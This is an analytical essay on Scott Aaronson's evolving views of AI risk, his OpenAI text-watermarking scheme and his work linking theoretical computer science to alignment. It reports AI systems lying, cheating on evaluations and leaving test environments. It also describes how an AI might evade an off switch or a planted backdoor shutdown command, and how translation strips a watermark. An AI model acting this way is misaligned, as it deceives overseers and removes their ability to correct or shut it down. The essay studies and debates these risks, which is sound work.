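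The last two differences concern who should decide. Aaronson wrote that the Orthodox expect little from public outreach and talk instead about a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would stop anyone from ever building a misaligned AI. One example is using an aligned AI to impose worldwide surveillance. He thought such an act might cause the very disaster it was meant to prevent, and he considered winning broad public support for an AI policy close to a moral duty. Kokotajlo replied that the public trusts experts about vaccines without understanding them, so it was more important to convince the experts. He asked whether Aaronson would still put outreach first if that looked likely to doom the world. He said the Orthodox shared Aaronson's worry about pivotal acts but thought that without one, somebody would eventually build a misaligned AI. He still wanted to drop the term, because it gave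 people an excuse to build more powerful AI in the belief that they would use it for good.

Other readers objected to the labels themselves. One, posting as "I", found the framing aggressive and "conflict-oriented", and said that the eight differences divide people within the real groups instead of separating the groups from each other. For example, many people who don't expect doom are wary of public campaigning. A reader called Ilio went through the list and sided with Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one. The labels are therefore a better guide to Aaronson's own opinions than to how the field divides. They also turned separate questions, on which people could change their minds one at a time, into a choice of sides.

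### Would the first failures be clumsy?

The first approach to alignment in Aaronson's lecture was the off switch. An AI needs power and hardware, so people who control both can shut it down. The usual Orthodox reply is that the AI will be smarter than those people, so it will foresee the attempt and prevent it. The same objection can be raised against any safeguard a person can think of. The reply is hard to test, because a safeguard that works on a weak system may still fail on a smarter one.

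Aaronson answered that research should assume that failures will come gradually and that an AI's first attempts to deceive people will be inept enough to catch. His friend Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, gave a reason to expect this in a comment on Aaronson's blog the following March. Barak doubted that an AI would hide its intentions flawlessly until it took over, since modern AIs do nothing flawlessly. More than a decade after the breakthrough in image recognition, they still sometimes mislabelled pictures in embarrassing ways.

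Aaronson doesn't need evidence for his assumption if he uses it only to choose research projects. If the first serious failure kills everyone, experiments on today's systems will probably have been useless, so a researcher who does them may as well plan for the world in which they help. But someone who thought that world had only a 10% chance could choose the same projects for the same reason, so using the assumption this way doesn't show how safe people are.

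Some evidence now supports it as a forecast. By 2025 Aaronson could point to AIs that had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their own evaluations, and in 2026 to AIs that had left their test environments. People caught these failures before they did much harm. But people can count only the failures they catch, which would not include a successful deception, so these cases can't show that every dangerous ability will first appear in a clumsy form.

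### Why he was not terrified in 2023

When Aaronson visited the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2023, his rationalist friends kept asking why he was not more frightened. They also asked how he could defend OpenAI, which had joined with Microsoft and drawn Google into a race to build more powerful AI. They approved of his safety work there but wondered why he did not seem "more sad and defeated" while doing it.

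Aaronson replied that March in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, beginning with an emotional reason. The argument for doom reminded him of school bullies and persecutors of intellectuals, who think they must control or destroy anyone cleverer than they are before that person turns on them. He had spent his life opposing that attitude. He expected Yudkowsky to find at least 30 flaws in the comparison, starting with the much larger gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and a genius than between a genius and a bully. Aaronson offered the comparison to explain his feelings, and it is not evidence of what an AI would do.

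Aaronson's main argument was against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so that a mind far beyond Einstein's might care only about making paperclips. He accepted that such a mind could exist, but denied that one was likely to arise without some effort to separate its intelligence from its goals, and jokingly proposed a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it helped to end slavery and emancipate women. In the Orthodox story, an AI masters human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never uses it to question its goal of making paperclips. He also doubted that powerful AIs would have a single fixed goal, since nobody could say whether ChatGPT's goal was to be helpful or to predict the next word.

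Aaronson's best example was the Second World War. He thought the more moral side won partly because it attracted more of the best scientists and philosophers. This is a weak test, because the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, which also had brilliant scientists, and because everyone on both sides was human. A reader called JimV pointed out that evolution gave people both their empathy and their competitiveness, whereas engineers will choose an AI's basic drives. Aaronson praised the comment, but it undercuts his argument. If learning improves people by building on sympathies they already have, it may do nothing for a mind that lacks them.

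The orthogonality thesis is also a claim about what is possible, which Aaronson granted. He and Yudkowsky disagreed instead about what kind of mind training is likely to produce, a question that neither a philosophical argument nor the history of the 1940s can settle.

### The 2% figures

The post also contains two 2% figures that are easy to confuse. Aaronson had earlier written that his "Faust parameter" might be as high as 0.02. This was the chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final) that he would accept for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took it for his estimate of how likely such a catastrophe was, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why the estimate was so low.

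Aaronson estimated a roughly 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought an existential catastrophe of some kind in the coming century was much more likely, and expected AI to be involved in any that happened, as it would be in everything else. But he imagined the survivors arguing about how much AI was to blame. He gave the AI race a similar or perhaps higher chance of playing a central role in saving humanity, and concluded that research should go ahead with "extreme caution".

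If the AI race is as likely to save humanity as to end it, the two chances roughly cancel out, and the choice between going ahead and never going ahead can depend on AI's other benefits. But a slower race is also possible. It might keep most of the chance of rescue while lowering the chance of extinction, and nothing in Aaronson's figures contradicts this.

The Faust parameter is harder to defend. With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and after 35 such bargains humanity would more likely than not be extinct. These are far better odds than Bankman-Fried's coin flip for the earth, but the objection Aaronson's readers had raised about FTX's customers also applies here, because the people who would bear the risk had not agreed to it. Aaronson was describing his own appetite for knowledge, not proposing a policy, and both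 figures date from March 2023, so they may not reflect what he thinks now.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Two years later Aaronson had moved much closer to the Orthodox, though he still didn't fully agree with them. Yudkowsky and his collaborator Nate Soares had sent him a draft of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" means sufficiently powerful AI. In a post of the same name, Aaronson wished he had reached his current position earlier, without needing events to "bonk" him over the head. He wrote that AI companies were racing each other and dropping their safety commitments, much as Yudkowsky had warned. He thought that even a reader who agreed with a quarter of the book would want governments to be more cautious about AI, and that citizens should press governments that refused.

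Aaronson still had two doubts. When he read the scenario in which an AI releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the earth's surface in hours or days, much of him still felt that it left out practical bottlenecks. He also did not know whether an AI's goals would be independent of its abilities in practice, a question he was about to debate with Soares at the LessOnline conference. In 2023 he had rejected this practical version of the orthogonality thesis, and much of his earlier calm had rested on that rejection. Now he called it a huge question without an obvious answer.

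Aaronson still held his original objection. A commenter called matt argued that nobody had achieved anything significant on alignment with a ten-year head start, because useful work required having an AI to study. Aaronson agreed, and said he still endorsed asking the Yudkowsky of 2008 what he, Aaronson, was supposed to do. He added that Yudkowsky's warnings might have made things worse, because they drew the attention of people like Elon Musk to powerful AI, and that attention played a direct role in the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI. By 2025, however, Aaronson had a straightforward answer to his own question: more regulation for safety and transparency, and more alignment research.

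This is milder than the book's title, which implies that nobody should build superhuman AI at all. Aaronson also found the timetable of *AI 2027* aggressive, but he could not rule out that within two years self-copying AI agents would be causing real damage, perhaps by taking over infrastructure or weapons.

### What he conceded in 2026

Aaronson found some good news in the break-outs he noted in August 2026. The AIs had so far left their test environments only to cheat on tests they had been given, not to pursue strange goals of their own. He also said that nobody had died and no infrastructure had gone down. A commenter called Glassmind Duo replied that AI had already helped people to kill. People using AI to kill is closer to the Reform fear of misuse than to the Orthodox fear of an AI with its own plans.

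It is less reassuring than it sounds that the AIs were doing what somebody asked. In the story Aaronson had told the Effective Altruism club, the AI that turns the solar system into paperclips is doing that too. A system that breaks into a server to get a better score has the same fault on a small scale, because it pursues its assigned goal in a way nobody wanted. People should be reassured by how little damage the AIs did, though that depends partly on how capable they were. Aaronson doubted that 2026 was "literally our last year alive", but he hoped the world would take this warning more seriously than earlier ones.

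Aaronson went further in his September 2026 post. He recalled that he and other sceptical computer scientists used to say they would see warning signs before an AI takeover, and that it would then be time to panic. AI agents would escape containment and conspire to hack websites, and AIs would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the Millennium Prize Problems. He now thought these things had happened, and he had no patience with people who kept choosing a new sign to wait for. He described his position as the sceptical one of 2006, honestly updated, and conceded that Yudkowsky had been right and he had been wrong.

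This concession was about what matters most, and it does not commit him to Yudkowsky's forecast of how things will end. In the same post he wrote that there was still "enormous uncertainty" about the rest of people's lives, and that much would depend on whether they managed to direct AI toward human flourishing. Someone who thought extinction nearly certain would be unlikely to leave that open. The news he relied on, a solved Millennium problem, is strong evidence of what AIs can do but little evidence of what a more powerful one would want, which was the subject of his debate with Soares.

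The concession is also consistent with Aaronson's old objection. He can admit that he was wrong to rank AI below climate change and still think that he could have done little about AI risk in 2008.

In his posts from late November 2026, Aaronson sounds more alarmed but is no more specific about extinction. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, he hoped that "this terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world his children would be glad to live in. He gave no figure for human survival, though in the same post he put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%, up from 95% before AIs proved an algebraic version. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method for finding them.

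A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he wrote that the past week was very much how he would have imagined the start of a singularity, and that he hoped it would stay within mathematics. He was also virtually certain that AI companies were holding back results that bore on the security of codes now in use, so it may already be spreading beyond mathematics. He had found nanobots the hardest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's story to believe, but when his wife had a sneezing fit at dinner, he told her he hoped it wasn't a swarm of nanobots, or that if it was, they were friendly.

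He has also become less sure that the answers are worth what people might lose. In 2023 he would have accepted up to a 2% risk of catastrophe to learn them. In August 2026 he asked whether he would even want a solution to P versus NP if it meant the end of mathematics as something people do and teach their children.

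## Aaronson's work between the AI safety communities and academic computer science

In 2022 OpenAI recruited Aaronson, who had for years asked the alignment movement what it wanted him to do. He told the story on the podcast AXRP (2023). A reader had asked on his blog what it would take for him to give up quantum computing and work on alignment. Aaronson replied that he would need a concrete problem he could make progress on. Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's safety group, saw the exchange and offered him a year at the company. Aaronson stayed in Austin and kept his quantum computing group, while OpenAI paid his salary so that he didn't have to teach.

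Since then he has often acted as a go-between for academic theorists and AI safety researchers, many of whom are rationalists or effective altruists. This role requires finding problems that both groups take seriously and people willing to change fields. It also requires money and the trust of both groups.

### From interactive proofs to a watermark

OpenAI recruited Aaronson with an analogy from his field. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power but may be lying. Suppose a superintelligent alien says White can always win at chess. A person couldn't play out every game to check this, but could rewrite the claim as a statement about polynomials, formulas built from additions and multiplications, and ask the alien for their values at random points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points, so a lie will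 almost certainly fail a later check. Theorists proved in 1990 that a verifier can use such questioning to check the answer to any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Christiano had helped convince OpenAI that people might check a superhuman AI in a similar way.

Aaronson never developed this beyond an analogy. The method works for chess because the rules define exactly what winning means, but nobody has an equally exact definition of an AI being good to people. In their weekly calls, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would praise Aaronson's other projects and then ask for the "complexity theoretic definition of goodness", on which Aaronson had little progress to report.

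Barak reached a similar point in *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), which grew out of a lecture for his deep learning course. It starts from the principle that checking an answer is easier than finding it. He compared overseeing a powerful AI to a technique in cryptography that lets a weak computer check the work of a strong one. With that technique, more checks can make the chance of error as small as desired. Barak noted that nobody could yet do this for machine learning. He and Aaronson are friends, so their agreement isn't wholly independent, but both found the same gap between the theorems and real AI systems.

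Aaronson therefore looked for smaller projects. He told the Effective Altruism club that he wanted projects that OpenAI could use in GPT or another current system, that addressed a real safety worry, and that theoretical computer science could contribute to. He had feared that nothing would meet all three conditions. On AXRP, he advised starting with a problem that is "more annoying than existential".

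He found one by asking how people would misuse GPT. Students would use it to cheat, propagandists to flood blogs with comments, and others to imitate someone's writing in order to incriminate them. Almost every misuse he could think of required hiding that GPT had written the text. So he designed a watermark, a secret statistical signal in the model's choice of words.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random. Aaronson replaced the random pick with a rule that uses a function whose key only OpenAI knows. The function gives each possible token a number r between 0 and 1, which depends on that token and the four before it. The rule then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability.

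Suppose the next word is "tired" with probability 0.75 or "hungry" with probability 0.25, and their secret numbers are 0.6 and 0.9. For "tired", 0.6 to the power of 1/0.75 is about 0.51. For "hungry", 0.9 to the power of 1/0.25 is about 0.66, which is larger, so the model writes "hungry". The secret numbers look random to anyone without the key, and over many such choices "tired" still comes up three-quarters of the time, so the watermark does not reduce the quality of the writing.

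The rule favours tokens with high secret numbers, so OpenAI can recognise them later. The detector works out each token's secret number, r, and adds up the values of ln(1/(1−r)). It doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. Ordinary text averages 1 per token. If every choice were like the one between "tired" and "hungry", watermarked text would average about 1.42. Over 200 tokens, ordinary text would score about 200, give or take 14, and watermarked text about 283.

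Aaronson also proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows in proportion to (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy, or unpredictability, per token and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the text needed, while cutting the chance of error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it. A list of prime numbers can hardly carry a watermark, because the model has almost no choices to make. In tests of a prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner, a few hundred tokens were usually enough. The watermark survives small edits, but a student can remove it by asking for an essay in French and running it through a translation program.

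OpenAI held the watermark back. In a survey it commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Willison (2024) quoted. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reported that almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reported that the company's public reasons were that people could easily evade the watermark and that it might be unfair to some groups, such as non-native English speakers. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it had prioritised tools for images and sound.

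Aaronson's three conditions did not cover whether a company would want to use a watermark that met them. A company that marks its text risks losing customers to one that doesn't, which a law can change but a theorem cannot. In October 2026 OpenAI added a note to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) saying that it was extending its provenance work to text in the European Union to comply with the EU AI Act. This may not involve Aaronson's scheme, because OpenAI had also explored labelling text through metadata. Meanwhile, academic researchers have taken up watermarking. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, held a workshop on it in 2025, and the conference's listing *Scott Aaronson* names him as an invited speaker.

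### Harder questions for theorists

Aaronson's next idea addressed the Orthodox fear that an AI would disable its own off switch. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two other computer scientists had shown how to plant a backdoor in a simple neural network, so that a secret input produces whatever output the planter chose. Even someone who could inspect the whole network would have to solve a problem that theorists have long failed to solve efficiently in order to find the backdoor. Some people saw the result as bad news for safety, but Aaronson suggested planting such a backdoor as a shutdown command that an AI could not find and remove, even if it could rewrite itself.

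The proof covers only very shallow networks, and Aaronson knew of ways an AI could get around the backdoor. It could train a successor without one, although it would then have to align the successor with itself. It could also add a rule that blocks any shutdown command it is about to give. The hidden command would therefore have to trigger something that the AI might do anyway.

He has since put broader questions to theorists. Stony Brook University's announcement of one of his lectures, *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, includes Christiano's no-coincidence principle, which is roughly the idea that if a mathematical object has a property far too unlikely to be luck, there is a reason for it that someone could write down. Suppose a neural network never gives a certain harmful answer, although a random network of the same size would give it for millions of inputs. If the principle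 holds for neural networks, something in the network's structure explains this, and anyone who had the explanation could trust the network without testing every input.

Aaronson also asks whether a short record of the training process could help explain what a network has learned, and whether anyone can prove how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Such a proof would partly answer Kokotajlo's question of whether methods that work on today's systems will still work on dangerous ones.

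*ARC's research agenda* describes related work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in Berkeley. Its researchers want to use a model's internal numbers and an explanation of its structure to estimate what it will do, at least as efficiently as they could by running it on samples. They also want a precise mathematical function that scores outputs as good or bad, which is close to what Sutskever asked for in 2022. The essay expresses doubt about how much the programme will do for safety. Aaronson also had doubts, saying on AXRP that the connection between this mathematics and alignment had always been much stronger in Christiano's mind than in his own, and that good answers might also make AI more capable.

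### Who has changed fields

Christiano is the obvious example of someone who moved from Aaronson's field into alignment. He took Aaronson's course on quantum complexity at MIT in about 2010, and his class project became a major joint paper on quantum money, a kind of currency that quantum mechanics makes hard to forge. After a doctorate in quantum computing, he went into alignment full-time. Alignment had already interested him as a student, so Aaronson can't take credit for the move. Christiano's influence on Aaronson is clearer, since he told Aaronson about the field and helped persuade OpenAI that it needed theorists.

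Aaronson has since brought the alignment movement's arguments to his own university. On 9 February 2026, he announced that he would host Nate Soares at UT Austin the next day for a short talk, followed by what he expected to be a very lively question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, open to anyone in the area (Aaronson, 2026). He had not accepted the book's whole argument, but he thought it deserved a hearing on campus.

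In September 2026 he went further and asked mathematical researchers to consider working on alignment themselves. Aaronson pointed to Mike Winer, a theoretical physicist who did a postdoc with Juan Maldacena at the Institute for Advanced Study before joining ARC. Many mathematicians had reason to consider the suggestion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that leading mathematicians had met at OpenAI's offices in early August to discuss what AI would leave for them to do. One of them, Daniel Litt, thought that human expertise in mathematics might be "totally lost". Aaronson was probably there too, since he wrote on 7 August that he was about to leave for an OpenAI workshop on the subject.

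The appeal is in tension with Aaronson's statement in the same post that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove another theorem. If that is true of him, it will soon be true of most people he was trying to recruit, and an AI that can settle famous conjectures can presumably also prove theorems about alignment. The best reply is that much of the work is deciding what to prove. Aaronson had said that ARC's papers read almost like calls for other people to formalise ARC's ideas. People also have good reason not to let an AI decide what counts as a safe AI.

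Newcomers may still have trouble finding a problem to work on. In the LessWrong discussion *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, one contributor recalled that MIRI had once tried to divide alignment into problems for mathematicians, but had mostly given up on solving them in time. The contributor was unsure which problems were still open and important, and thought someone should organise them so that mathematicians could understand them.

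No one knows how many researchers have moved into AI safety because of Aaronson. He wrote that dozens of colleagues had made the same decision, but he did not claim to have caused it, and by early December less than three months had passed since his appeal. In the best-documented case of his blog bringing someone into AI safety, Leike recruited Aaronson himself.

### Who pays

Much of the money for this work at UT Austin comes from a funder close to effective altruism. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, lists a grant of $1.65 million over three years for research led by Aaronson on AI safety and computational complexity. It also lists $885,000 over two years for AI safety research and field-building at the university, led by the philosopher Christian Tarsney and the computer scientist Brad Knox. Open Philanthropy recommended both grants.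 It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell (GiveWell, 2017), and it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The $885,000 probably paid for the university's AI+Human Objectives Initiative, whose 13 faculty members include Aaronson, Tarsney and Knox. The members come from fields including linguistics, economics and journalism, and they particularly emphasize how AI agents make decisions. *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research* (Wolman, 2025) described it as a two-year initiative and reported Knox's hope that it would bring together academic research and the EA-influenced AI safety movement. In November 2025, UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes* reported an award to the initiative from Coefficient Giving. It is unclear whether this is the same money or a further grant, because Aaronson had already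 mentioned Open Philanthropy's support in his foreword to a guest post by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, one of the initiative's leaders.

A funder can influence research just by choosing which questions to pay for. A little evidence suggests that the initiative's members don't all follow the movement's priorities. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman set aside the possibility that AI kills everyone and asked what people would lose if AI did all necessary work. He concluded that such a world could be better overall, even if people had good reason to grieve for what was gone. But one essay can't show which projects nobody proposed because they seemed unlikely to get a grant.

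The more serious problem is that so many researchers depend on the same funder. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* reports more than $800,000 in Coefficient Giving awards to its faculty for AI safety research, and University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports another $412,500. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $4 billion of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. It has begun to attract other donors, but they have mostly given to global health. Nothing suggests that the couple's fortune is as fragile as Bankman-Fried's, but if they changed their priorities, many university researchers would lose support at once, as the Future Fund's grantees did in 2022.

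Aaronson has also refused startup equity. In June 2026 he wrote that it was making many of his friends rich, and that he had turned it down mainly to remain a neutral commentator. A grant is a smaller conflict of interest than shares because it doesn't grow when an AI company does well, but it still gives him a reason to stay on good terms with the people who pay for his research.

### Whether both sides trust him

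Theorists listen to Aaronson because of his work on quantum computing. He has won the ACM Prize in Computing, belongs to the National Academy of Sciences, and was due to receive the Trevisan Prize in June 2026 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. His reputation makes it harder for other academics to dismiss alignment as a hobby, but it is not evidence that his forecasts are right. He has admitted that he was wrong about AI for many years.

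Some people who fear AI think Aaronson's experience counts against the AI companies. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, took an interview in which Aaronson discussed his time on what Metacast calls OpenAI's "superalignment team" as proof that the companies' safety work is inadequate. Aaronson's account does show that OpenAI had no theory of what it was trying to align AI with, and that its chief scientist knew this. But Aaronson was one theorist, working mostly from Texas, and he said the best progress was coming from other people's experiments. His account is better evidence about the state of the theory than about everything the companies were doing.

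Academics have several reasons for distrust. Dorf, the law professor, blamed effective altruism's reasoning for the FTX fraud. Aaronson told the Effective Altruism club that AI ethics researchers, who worry about biased systems and greedy companies, and alignment researchers "despise each other". He wanted one scientific field to cover both sets of concerns. Some mathematicians now object to any use of AI in mathematics. *News, rumors, gossip*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, reports that Max Weinreich, a specialist in algebraic dynamics, has argued for "total opposition" to it. Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, wants mathematicians to stop asking language models to prove new theorems. These mathematicians object to AI and the companies that make it more than to the rationalists, but Aaronson is unlikely to win them over because he has worked for OpenAI.

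Aaronson shares part of their concern. After OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, 25 Fields Medalists published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, setting out the values they wanted mathematics to keep. Aaronson conceded to the letter's critics that it made no clear demand, but he endorsed it because he also wanted human understanding to stay at the centre of research. He still expected AI to change mathematics permanently. He gave his fear of misaligned AI as one reason not to hand the subject over to machines yet.

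OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022 in the hope that a weak verifier could check a much more powerful prover. By September 2026, mathematicians could do something like this with formal proofs. A computer had checked OpenAI's 166-page solution, though he doubted anyone had yet read and understood it.
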